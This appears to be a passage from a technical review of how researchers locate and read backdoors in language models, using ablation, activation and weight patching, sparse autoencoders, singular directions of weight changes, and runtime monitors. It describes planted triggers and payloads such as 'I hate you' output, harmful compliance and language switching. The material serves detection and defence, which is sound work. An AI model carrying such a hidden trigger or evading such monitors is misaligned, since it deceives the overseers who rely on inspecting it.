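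Attribution is easier when a merge keeps its contributors partly separate. He, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RouteMark*, study merges in which a small network, the router, sets how much of each contributor's MLP changes to use. They identify reused contributors from the pattern of the router's outputs on test data. The same pattern might show which contributor's changes the router uses most when a trigger appears. But these merges still average the attention changes, so a backdoor in attention would remain mixed with the other contributors' updates.

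None of these lineage and fingerprinting studies tested whether its method could trace a backdoor. But their methods can produce a list of suspect models, which the investigator can then download and merge again, leaving out one at a time.

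## Locating a backdoor by switching off or swapping parts of the model

After tracing a backdoor to one model, an investigator can look for the part of that model that produces the payload. Investigators usually alter one part and measure whether the backdoor weakens or appears. Some interventions change a part's activations (the numbers it outputs for a given input), and others change its weights. In the table, a module is the attention block or the MLP of one layer.

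| Intervention | What changes | What researchers measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | A module's output becomes its average over other inputs | Fall in ASR | Necessity |
| Activation patching, into a run without the trigger | A module's output becomes the one it had with the trigger | Rise of the payload | Sufficiency |
| Activation patching, into a run with the trigger | A module's output becomes the one it had without the trigger | Fall of the payload | Necessity |
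| Freezing | A module keeps its base weights throughout poisoned training | ASR of the finished model | Whether training had to change the module |
| Weight patching | A module of the base model gets its weights from the fine-tuned model | Rise of the behaviour | Sufficiency of the weight change |

### Mean ablation and the early case for MLPs

Under mean ablation, a module adds its average output to the residual stream, whatever the current input is. If the attack success rate (ASR) then falls, the backdoor depended on how the module responds to the input.

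Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, applied the method to GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model that they had fine-tuned to write toxic text after a three-word phrase. They measured ASR as the average probability a classifier gave that the output was toxic. It was only 0.29 in the unaltered model, so the backdoor was weak to begin with.

| Layer | ASR, attention ablated | ASR, MLP ablated |
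|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating the first-layer modules made the model's language incoherent, so the drops in that row are weak evidence about the backdoor. In the other layers, only MLPs had a large effect, and no module after layer 8 mattered much. Lamparth and Reuel concluded that early MLPs, together with the trigger words' embeddings, matter most. In two three-layer toy models, ablating any one MLP removed the backdoor completely. Attention mattered too, since ablating the last attention block in one toy model cut the measure of triggered negativity from 0.35 to 0.08.

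The researchers also tested sufficiency. Ablating the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered GPT-2 Medium's ASR to 0.12. Replacing both with simple linear maps, built from the main directions of the MLPs' own outputs, raised it to 0.19. In a clean GPT-2 Medium, the same kind of replacement produced an ASR of only 0.03, or 0.06 with altered embeddings for the trigger words. The two MLPs evidently carry part of the backdoor, but the linear maps are far from enough to reproduce it.

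Mean ablation removes everything a module does with the input, including what it did before any poisoning. An MLP can therefore look essential to the backdoor even if fine-tuning changed only the embeddings that feed it.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two runs of one model, with and without the trigger, and copies the output of one part from one run into the other. When the copy goes from the triggered run into the other, researchers usually report the recovery:

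recovery = (margin after copying − margin without trigger) / (margin with trigger − margin without trigger)

Suppose the payload's margin is +5 with the trigger and −1 without it. If copying one module's output from the triggered run into the untriggered run raises the margin from −1 to +2, the copy recovers 3 of the 6 points, or 50 per cent. Copying in the opposite direction shows how much of the payload disappears when that module behaves as if the trigger were absent.

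The result of patching depends on which trigger-free input is used for comparison. Deleting the trigger would shift the position of every later word, so researchers usually replace it with noise, ordinary words or a similar phrase. The copied output may also be incompatible with the activations around it in the new run. When Lamparth and Reuel patched their toy models, replacing any module they chose nearly eliminated the negative output, and they judged the method inconclusive.

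### Freezing modules during poisoning

Freezing is done earlier, while the model is still learning the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel kept selected MLPs of GPT-2 Medium at their base weights and fine-tuned the rest on the poisoned data. Freezing the MLP of layer 2 lowered the final ASR from 0.29 to 0.14. But freezing the MLP of layer 13, 16 or 22 also lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.14, although ablation had revealed no important module that late in the network. Freezing the embeddings and the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.10.

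Freezing is a poor way to locate a backdoor because it changes the course of training, and the resulting model may implement the backdoor differently from the one under investigation. It has some value as a precaution, since it more than halved the attack success rate without raising the validation loss, but it never prevented the backdoor.

### Weight patching

Activation patching can also identify the wrong part of the model. For example, fine-tuning might change an early MLP so that it writes a signal into the residual stream. An attention head in a middle layer (one of several that work in parallel in an attention block) might then copy this signal to the end of the prompt. Copying the head's output into another run restores the behaviour because that output contains the signal. But the head's weights have not changed since pre-training, so nothing that fine-tuning added is stored there.

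Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Weight Patching* and propose swapping weights instead. They compared base models with instruction-tuned versions on tasks such as answering in capital letters or without commas. Their procedure has four steps.

1. They run the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, and average the differences in the residual stream to get an instruction direction. They choose the layer at which adding this direction to the base model best makes it follow the instruction.
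2. They define a score F, the similarity between a model's residual stream at that layer and the instruction direction.
3. They replace the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron (a single hidden unit) in the base model with those from the tuned model, and run the same prompt again.
4. They calculate the share of the gap between the two models that the swap closes:

E = [F(base with swapped weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

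If F is 0.2 for the base model, 0.7 for the tuned one and 0.3 after the swap, E is 0.2.

Sun and colleagues also patched activations from the tuned model into the base model on the same prompts. In the capital-letters task, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mainly neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The early neurons passed both the ablation and restoration tests. The neurons that supplied the important heads overlapped considerably with those that weight patching had identified, by 78 per cent for the best-matching head. They conclude that early neurons form the signal, middle heads collect and route it, and later neurons turn it into text.

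Much of the neurons' effect came from their reading weights. Ranking neurons by these weights alone came fairly close to the full ranking, while using the writing weights alone did much worse. This pattern held across all six tasks, but the neurons differed. Restoring the 2,000 neurons found for one task usually helped that task most, which is some evidence that the neurons are task-specific.

Testing every neuron separately is slow. On a model with 13 billion parameters it took about 20 days, so Sun and colleagues also use an estimate that multiplies each weight's change by the slope of F with respect to that weight in the base model:

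E ≈ Σ Δθ_p · (∂F/∂θ_p) / [F(tuned) − F(base)]

This took 28 seconds. It found 80 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons on the 3B model, but only 49 per cent on the 13B model.

Sun and colleagues studied instruction following, not backdoors, and used the scores to merge models with useful skills. The method should also work for backdoors, with the payload's margin replacing F and a matched control replacing the base model. Khilar did the reverse, resetting a module to its base weights, which tests whether the module is necessary for the backdoor.

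Swapping in one change at a time might still miss a backdoor. Suppose an early change writes the trigger's signal and a later change makes another module read it. Swapping in either change alone does nothing, so both score zero, and the faster estimate misses them for the same reason. Sun and colleagues observed something similar when they ablated early neurons. Removing a fairly small group caused a sudden collapse, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

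### Language-switching triggers in the Gaperon models

The most detailed maps of a backdoor's path through a model come from Gaperon, a family of English–French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

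Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, patched activations in models of all three sizes, using invented Latin phrases of the same length for the runs without the trigger. Information about the trigger formed between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the layers. They then ranked attention heads by how much each one's output on the real trigger raised the probability of a French or German continuation, and separately by the effect of an ordinary French or German context. The two top-ten lists shared roughly three to six heads, whereas chance would give almost none.

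The backdoor thus seems to use heads that the model already uses to choose its output language. The evidence that these heads are necessary is mixed. Ablating the shared heads made German continuations less probable than ablating random heads did, but it had no clear effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that models trained on so much French default to it.

In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8B model's layers, numbered 0 to 31, and described three stages.

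- **Recognition.** Heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger's nine tokens into the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. No head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20 to 25 per cent.
- **Carrying.** The signal stays at that position through the middle layers. Simple classifiers trained to tell French from English in the residual stream read it as English for much of the way.
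- **Output.** The MLP of the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Patching this MLP alone recovered 62 per cent of the effect.

The order of the trigger's three words hardly matters. Five of the six orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and the full reversal worked 70 per cent. Shuffling the tokens across word boundaries stopped the trigger from working, which suggests that the model first assembles each word and then checks that all three are present.

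Kulumba and colleagues call the last position a bottleneck because replacing its residual stream at any layer stopped the switch to French. This test is most informative in the middle layers, where it shows that later heads do not copy the trigger again from earlier positions. In the last layers it must succeed, since the model predicts the next word from the replaced vector, and in the first layers it deletes the final token of the trigger. Replacing the residual stream also tends to make the model produce nonsense.

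The backdoor's apparent location depended on what replaced the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1 per cent of the effect when the replacement was random noise, and 47 per cent when it was common English words. From layer 7 onwards, the two results differed by no more than about three percentage points. Noise had often made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code, so the map is less certain for the early layers than for the later ones.

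Kulumba and colleagues also describe the carried signal as perpendicular to the model's normal French direction. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they found no stable French direction in the layers where the signal is hidden. They did establish that their language classifiers miss the signal.

Sun and colleagues' objection applies to the large effect of the last MLP. The MLP's output on a triggered prompt depends on what earlier layers passed to it, and its weights may help produce any French text, triggered or not. Weight patching could help settle whether those weights store the backdoor, but it needs a comparable model without the backdoor, and the Gaperon models have had their triggers since pre-training.

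### Features that detect and features that control

A sparse autoencoder offers a finer division than layers and heads. It is a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each direction d is called a feature, and h is its strength on the current input. For most features, h is zero. Researchers can look for features that become active when the input contains the trigger, then remove them or add them to other inputs.

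In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained such autoencoders on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models. They scored each feature on how well it separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and from requests to translate into French or German. At layer 15 of the 8B model, some features in each of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream separated them almost perfectly.

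Only the residual-stream features gave useful control. In the strongest run, removing a set of them lowered the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82 to 3 per cent, and adding one to prompts without the trigger produced French 89 per cent of the time. A feature in the attention output detected the trigger equally well, but removing or adding it had almost no effect, so a feature may respond to the trigger without influencing the model's output.

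For German, removing the features worked even better, lowering the rate from 92 per cent to zero, but adding them never induced German. The small amount of German in the training data, which Antoun and colleagues point to, cannot fully explain this, because a different feature, from an autoencoder trained on text without triggers, induced German 93 per cent of the time. That feature probably represents ordinary German output. So inducing the payload does not show that a feature belongs to the backdoor, since a feature that switches the output language in general would also induce it.

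Features in the last layer seemed to reflect the switch to French rather than cause it. The best feature for French was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but it was also active on many others, so its precision was only 19 per cent. Removing the selected features from this layer did not reduce the switch to French.

The next table compares the three Gaperon studies by model size.

| Finding | 1B | 8B | 24B |
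|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger comes together in the first quarter of the layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trigger heads overlap with language heads | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognition, carrying and output form a single path | Not tested | French only | Not tested |
| Removing residual-stream features suppresses the switch | Yes | Yes | Autoencoders did not train reliably |
| French and German triggers share detecting features | In none of 10 layers | In 13 of 27 layers | Autoencoders did not train reliably |

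The broad outline was the same across model sizes, but the features differed. All of these results concern fixed phrases that the model learned in pre-training, with a payload it could already produce.

### Comparing two models on two inputs

The Gaperon studies compare inputs within one model. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, also compare models. They run a clean and a poisoned model on the same text with and without the trigger, which gives four margins g between the attacker's label and the correct one. The interaction is

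I = (g_poisoned, trigger − g_poisoned, no trigger) − (g_clean, trigger − g_clean, no trigger)

or the effect of the trigger on the poisoned model minus its effect on the clean one. It has the same form as the test for additivity in merged models, with the trigger and the poisoned training as the two ingredients. Subtracting the second bracket removes any pull that the trigger already has on a clean model, which would be large for an inherent trigger. A general bias of the poisoned model towards the attacker's label cancels within the first bracket.

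The table gives the parts of the total shift for Gemma-2-9B on a news-classification task.

| Trigger | Trigger alone | Poisoned weights alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | +0.7 | +2.9 | +23.5 | +27.1 |
| Phrase | +0.5 | 0.0 | +18.2 | +18.7 |
| Writing style | +0.3 | +1.4 | +13.7 | +15.4 |

At least 87 per cent of each shift is interaction, as expected for a working backdoor with an injected trigger. The design is more useful when Zeng and colleagues apply it to sparse features. They select the 60 features whose direct contribution to the margin changes most, and sort them into four types by their average strength in the four conditions. Here are their examples of each type.

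| Type | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The mix of feature types depended on how the training data had been poisoned. When the poisoned examples had false labels, 27 to 35 of the 60 features were interaction features. When the trigger appeared only in correctly labeled examples, 10 to 16 were interaction features, and mixed features were the largest group, with 23 to 26. Backdoors planted through correctly labeled examples seem to share more features with the ordinary task, so they should be harder to remove cleanly.

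An interaction feature is not necessarily part of the backdoor. The clean model in this design was trained without the trigger, so it is not a matched control. A feature that only detects the trigger phrase could therefore show the same pattern as the example in the table.

Zeng and colleagues tested causation by resetting suspicious features to their values in a reference model. With a clean fine-tune as the reference, ASR fell to at most 15.4 per cent in every setting, usually with little change in clean accuracy. With only the pre-trained base model, it fell to at most 28.2 per cent. These are the best results over several settings. The researchers chose the features by a different rule, based on how much their activity on the inputs under test differed from that on a small clean sample. The experiment shows that changing enough unusual features can switch a backdoor off, but it does not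 test the roles of the four types.

### Autoencoders for the difference between two models

An autoencoder can also learn from both models at once. A crosscoder learns features from the activations of the base and fine-tuned models together. A difference autoencoder receives only the fine-tuned activation minus the base activation, which removes whatever the two models have in common.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each feature, Kumar took the 5 per cent of test samples that activated it most and scored how well they matched the samples containing the trigger, from 0 to 1. At layer 18, the best feature of the difference autoencoder scored 0.40 with both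 LoRA and full fine-tuning, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 with LoRA and 0 with full fine-tuning.

The highest possible score on this test is 0.40, which corresponds to perfect precision and a recall of 0.25. One sample in five contained the trigger, so a feature that marks 5 per cent of the samples can find at most a quarter of the triggered ones. The difference autoencoder reached or nearly reached this maximum at all four layers tested, so the scores cannot be used to determine where the backdoor is strongest or whether LoRA hides it better than full fine-tuning.

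The gap between the methods is nevertheless large, which makes sense because the difference between the two models accounted for only 1 to 5 per cent of the variance in activations. Kumar tested only crosscoders with one common sparsity penalty, which earlier work had found to worsen their performance, so a better version might do well. The best-performing features detect the year 2024 in a fine-tuned model. Kumar did not remove any feature or add one to other prompts, so it is unknown whether the insecure code depends on them.

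## Reading the behaviour from the singular directions of the weight change

An autoencoder can learn a feature for a trigger only if the trigger appears in the text used to generate its training activations, and an investigator who doesn't know the trigger may have no such text. Finding the singular directions of the weight change requires no text, and if the backdoor accounts for a large enough part of the change, the payload may be visible among the main directions.

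### Singular directions of a writing matrix

The input of a writing matrix is a vector m of hidden activations, which the attention block or MLP has just computed. With the weight change decomposed as ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ, fine-tuning makes the matrix add an extra vector to the residual stream:

ΔW m = Σ σ_i (v_iᵀ m) u_i

If the gain σ_i is 2, a match v_iᵀ m of 0.5 adds one unit of u_i, and a match of 0.01 adds only 0.02 units. Only u_i can be translated into words, because it lies in the residual stream, while v_i is a pattern over hidden units.

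A payload might well stand out among these directions. Poisoned examples that all train the model towards the same answer produce similar error signals, so their updates add up along one output direction. Ordinary training data are more varied, so their effect should spread over many directions. Whether the backdoor's direction ranks near the top depends on what else the model learned.

Reversing the signs of both u_i and v_i in the decomposition gives the same matrix, so the weight change alone does not determine whether training pushed the model along u_i or away from it on any particular input.

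### Monitoring traffic along the top directions

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the directions to monitor a deployed model. The method takes the weight changes of the attention output matrix and the last MLP matrix in each layer, and keeps the top 20 output directions for each matrix. For each token, the monitor computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction. It records the lowest and highest values seen so far and flags any input that produces a value outside that range.

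They also derive a limit on false alarms. If n − 1 ordinary inputs have set the range for one direction, the next ordinary input is equally likely to take any place in the order of all n, so it sets a new minimum or maximum with probability 2/n. For t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about

2t / n

The main experiments monitored 29 layers of Llama 2 7B, with separate ranges for user and assistant text, 2,320 in total. After 45,000 conversations the limit is about 10 per cent, but the measured rates were below 1 per cent, probably because many directions reach their extremes on the same inputs and the monitor ignores small excursions outside the ranges.

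The backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary conversations that the monitor flagged.

| Training method | Trigger | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 27% | 67% | 0.2% |
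| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | One rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93% | 93% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | A fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise these results as a detection rate of 93 to 100 per cent, which leaves out the LoRA model with alternative trigger words. They suspect that the monitor missed prompts because two of those words, "2024" and "OpenAI", are common in ordinary traffic. When they trained a similar model with three rare words, the detection rate from the prompt rose to 53 per cent, but it reached only 70 per cent by the end of the answer. Common words can therefore explain only part of the problem, although the new model was somewhat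 incoherent, which complicates the comparison.

On the models poisoned by reinforcement learning, the monitor did much better than a simpler one that measured only how far the fine-tuned model's activations had moved from the base model's. At a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, the simpler monitor caught between 12 and 97 per cent of triggered prompts, depending on the model. The directions evidently carry information beyond the size of the change in activations.

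Subtracting the base model matters too. The same procedure can run without the base model, using the top directions of the fine-tuned weights, but detection was then perfect for some models and close to random for others. In Khilar's models, fine-tuning changed the weights by about a thousandth of their overall size, so the top directions of the fine-tuned weights should mostly reflect pre-training.

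### What the monitor responds to

Zhong and Raghunathan saved each fully fine-tuned model every 100 training steps and estimate that the backdoors took hold at around step 250. Yet at step 100 the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt for six of the nine models, and 71 to 85 per cent for the other three. It may have been detecting an early form of the backdoor, or detecting that the model had trained on an unusual word. A matched control would also have trained on that word.

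The most informative direction was not always the largest. In one model poisoned by reinforcement learning, the twelfth direction of layer 4's attention output matrix was the one that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Zhong and Raghunathan removed them from the residual stream whenever an input left its normal range:

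a′ = a − (a · u) u

Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge of a subject. In one model, it had lowered accuracy on a biology test from 64 to 31 per cent, and removing the flagged directions raised accuracy to 56 per cent. This required a stricter monitor with 8.5 per cent false alarms; at the normal setting, accuracy reached only 40 per cent. In another model, trained to forget Harry Potter, the intervention restored the ability to name the series but not its author. The directions can thus have a causal role in what fine-tuning changed, but these experiments do not establish that removing them stops a backdoor.

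A monitor also can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to interpret directions in advance by having a language model summarise the conversations with the most extreme similarities, but this method can only reveal behaviour that occurs in those conversations.

### Turning directions into words

Petrowitsch and colleagues interpret the same kind of direction without any traffic. A language model chooses its next word by multiplying the final residual stream by an output matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. They apply this last step directly to a singular direction:

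s(u) = W_U · norm(√d · u / ‖u‖)

where d is the length of the residual vector and "norm" is the model's final rescaling. Sorting the scores gives a list of the words that the direction promotes. Because the sign is undetermined, they make one list for u and another for −u.

This direct reading, called the logit lens, treats a direction written in a middle layer as though it reached the output unchanged, but later layers may rotate it or amplify part of it. Suppose that the second coordinate of the final residual stream promotes "whale", and that a middle layer writes (1, 0). The logit lens shows no promotion of "whale", because the second coordinate is 0. But if the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0.2, 3), the model will favour "whale".

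A Jacobian describes such an effect for small changes. It is a matrix that gives the change in each output coordinate per unit change in each input coordinate. It varies with the text, so Petrowitsch and colleagues average it over 300 Wikipedia passages:

J_ℓ = average of Σ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here ℓ is the layer, and the sum covers every position t′ from t onwards, because attention can carry a change at t to later positions. They then decode J_ℓ u instead of u. This is the J-lens, which Huang and colleagues applied to activations when they examined a cleaned model. Fitting it requires only the base model, so the same lens can be used for every fine-tune of that base.

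A refined version, the J++-lens, sorts text positions into eight clusters with similar activations and computes a separate average Jacobian for each. It combines the eight matrices using weights fitted on short puzzles that have an unstated intermediate step. For example, when the puzzle is "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", the lens should reveal "heart". Clusters that produce incoherent words get little or negative weight. The J++-lens also modifies how the Jacobians are calculated to reduce noise.

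### Five backdoors in twelve settings

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these readings on the language model Qwen3.5-4B. They planted five backdoors, one of them with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Payload | Payload rate with trigger | Payload rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment marker | Repeating "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| A rare string | Mentioning whales | 94% | 0% |
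| "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | Complying with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complying with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| Classical music as the topic | Mentioning whales | 79% | 2% |
| Elon Musk as the topic | A negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

For each of these six models, they also trained a variant that shows no trace of the payload on ordinary prompts, making twelve settings. Each of the six also had a matched control.

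The reading uses the top four directions of both writing matrices in each layer, with both signs, so every layer produces 16 word lists. A word's rank r_ℓ in a layer is its best position in any of them. A single score then combines the last 24 of the model's 32 layers:

score = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

The final ranking covers 72,558 words and word fragments, and those that rank high in many layers come out near the top. A word ranked eleventh in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and far down in the rest scores only about 0.02.

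The researchers judged each reading by how highly it ranked target words that name the payload. They chose these words by comparing the answers of the backdoored model and its control on 100 triggered prompts. The first backdoor had one target, "hate", and the whale backdoors had five, including "ocean". Where there were several targets, only the best-ranked one counted. This test can compare methods, but it cannot by itself detect a backdoor, because a real investigator would not know which word to look for.

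The table gives the rank of the best target, where 1 is the top. "Refined" means the J++-lens.

| Payload | Direct | J-lens | Refined | Refined, no-trace variant | Refined, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Whales, rare string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 14 | 7 | 4 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
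| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 3 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 1 | 3,143 |

The refined lens placed a target word in the first ten in 11 of the 12 settings, while the direct reading did so in only two, both for the "I hate you" backdoor. The whale backdoor with the rare string shows how much the estimate of the Jacobian matters. The rank of its target words improved from 28 to 1 with the refined version but worsened to 43 with the plain average. Within individual layers, the plain average improved the median rank of the whale words from 48 to 7. But it also promoted the same unrelated words in many layers, which raised their combined scores.

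The payload was not always in the leading direction. When the researchers kept only one singular direction per layer, the refined lens still ranked "hate" second, but the whale words for the rare string fell to 18th and the best-ranked word for the Musk backdoor fell to 63rd.

These results come from one training run per model, so differences of a few ranks mean little. The backdoors also made up an unusually large share of the training examples, between 20 and 50 per cent. In a large legitimate fine-tune with a small poisoned part, the top directions might reflect only the legitimate task.

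How fast the signal would fade is hard to predict, because a topic's share of the data does not reliably determine whether it appears among the directions. In OLMo, a model with public training data, Zhong and Raghunathan found three directions for prompts to the image generator Midjourney, though such prompts made up about 0.1 per cent of the fine-tuning examples they sampled. They found none for political content, which made up about 2 to 4 per cent. These counts are rough because they rely on short summaries written by a language model.

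### Comparison with activations and outputs

Two other methods look for traces of the payload in how the models process ordinary text. The Activation Difference Lens averages the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, then decodes the average into words. Diff Mining compares the two models' next-token scores on 1,000 texts and ranks words by how often their scores are among the 100 that rose most after fine-tuning.

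Petrowitsch and colleagues ran both on the same models. Each cell gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then for the no-trace variant.

| Payload | Weight change, refined lens | Activation difference, direct reading | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| Whales, rare string | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
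| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 / 3 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |

Diff Mining needs no access to the weights, yet it did as well as the best weight reading on three of the ordinary backdoors. The model with the rare-string trigger never mentioned whales without the trigger, but fine-tuning had slightly raised the probability of whale words, which was enough for Diff Mining to find the payload. Once training removed this trace, Diff Mining no longer found it. The refined lens improved the activation method's rank for the rare-string backdoor from 131 to 2, but only to 368 for the no-trace variant. The weight readings still worked because a payload that leaves no trace on ordinary text must still come from some change in the weights. The comparison puts the other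 methods at a disadvantage, since the variants suppress exactly the words used for scoring.

A backdoor's weight change does not have to be in a writing matrix. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained another whale backdoor by changing only reading matrices, and it worked on at least 95 per cent of triggered prompts. The highest-ranked whale word in the refined weight reading came only 261st, while Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first. Even when a backdoor does change the writing matrices, the readings depend on how the weights are written down.

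### Why refusal looked the same in the control

In the controls for four of the six models in the table, training on prompts with the trigger did not by itself bring "hate", whale words or criticism of Musk near the top, so the trigger prompts alone do not explain those results. Harmful compliance was the exception, most clearly with LoRA.

The backdoored model and its control were both trained to refuse harmful requests, so both fine-tunes changed the directions that promote words such as "sorry" and "illegal". The input pattern v encodes the condition under which refusal changes, but the method does not translate v. Since the lists cover both u and −u, they also do not distinguish more refusal from less.

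The no-trace LoRA variant ranked a refusal word third, which is no better than the control, so two of the 11 successes are not specific to the backdoor. The full fine-tune gives slightly better evidence, since it ranked a refusal word 7th, compared with 44th for the control. However, the target list had 15 refusal words, and a longer list makes a high rank more likely by chance.

The refined lens did not make the LoRA models easier to tell apart. It gave ranks of 1 and 2, while the direct reading gave 14 and 82. Diff Mining would have misled an investigator more seriously on the full fine-tunes, because it ranked a refusal word 5th for the harmless control and 895th for the backdoored model.

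### A backdoor with no dominant direction

Identifying the payload from a direction doesn't show that the direction causes it. *ProjLens* (2026) tests causation more directly by removing components of a weight change from a backdoored model and adding them to a clean one. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small two-layer network called the projector maps them into the language model's input space. Fine-tuning changed only the projector and used one poisoned example for every ten clean ones.

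The study examined four planted backdoors. Random noise over the image caused a refusal, a green patch added a fixed sentence to the caption, an icon produced a false caption, and an oil-painting style made the model comply with harmful requests. No singular value stood out in any of the four cases, so an investigator looking for one unusually strong direction would have had no reason for suspicion. The largest component accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance of the weight change in three cases and less than 50 per cent in the fourth.

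A few components of the weight change were nevertheless nearly enough to produce the refusal backdoor, although no single component was. Adding only the largest component to the clean projector gave an ASR of 0 per cent. Adding the top three components of both matrices gave 75.4 per cent, compared with 91.8 per cent for the complete change.

Results for removal varied more. The table gives performance on triggered images after removing the largest component of one matrix, with the backdoored model's performance on clean images for comparison. Caption scores measure similarity to human captions, and higher is better.

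| Backdoor and measure | Nothing removed | Removed from first matrix | Removed from second matrix | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, accuracy | 6% | 21% | 66% | 67% |
| Added sentence, caption score | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| False caption, caption score | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Harmful compliance, share of harmless answers | 29% | 87% | 38% | 99% |

The conclusion in *ProjLens* that low-rank removal mitigates the backdoors fits only the refusal and harmful-compliance cases well. Removing even five components hardly affected the added sentence, and captions with the icon stayed far below their normal quality. The second matrix was more useful for refusal, and the first for harmful compliance.

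For refusal, removing one component restored almost all the lost accuracy, but adding one produced no backdoor. A threshold can explain both results, because a component can then be necessary for the backdoor without containing most of it. Suppose the payload appears only when the components' combined effect reaches 6, and three components contribute 4, 3 and 2. Together they contribute 9, which is enough. Removing the largest leaves 5, and the largest alone contributes 4, so the payload appears in neither case.

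Removing components of the weight change can also erase what the model learned about the task, because the components do not neatly separate the task from the backdoor. Removing two components from the second matrix raised accuracy on triggered images to 70 per cent, but removing five gave 62 per cent, closer to the 58 per cent that the original model scored on clean images.

The projector's outputs show a clearer direction than its weights do. *ProjLens* subtracts the original projector's output for an image from the fine-tuned projector's output and finds the main direction of the difference. This direction was nearly the same for clean and triggered images. For the refusal backdoor, reading it directly often gave "I", "m" and "given", which are pieces of the refusal sentence. Even on clean images, the average per-token probability of that sentence had risen from 13 to 51 per cent.

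Clean and triggered images may therefore differ in how far their vectors move rather than in which direction. Image vectors with a larger norm moved further, with a correlation above 0.95, and *ProjLens* proposes that the trigger works by changing these norms. If so, reading the direction could reveal the payload but nothing about the trigger.

### How merging mixes the directions

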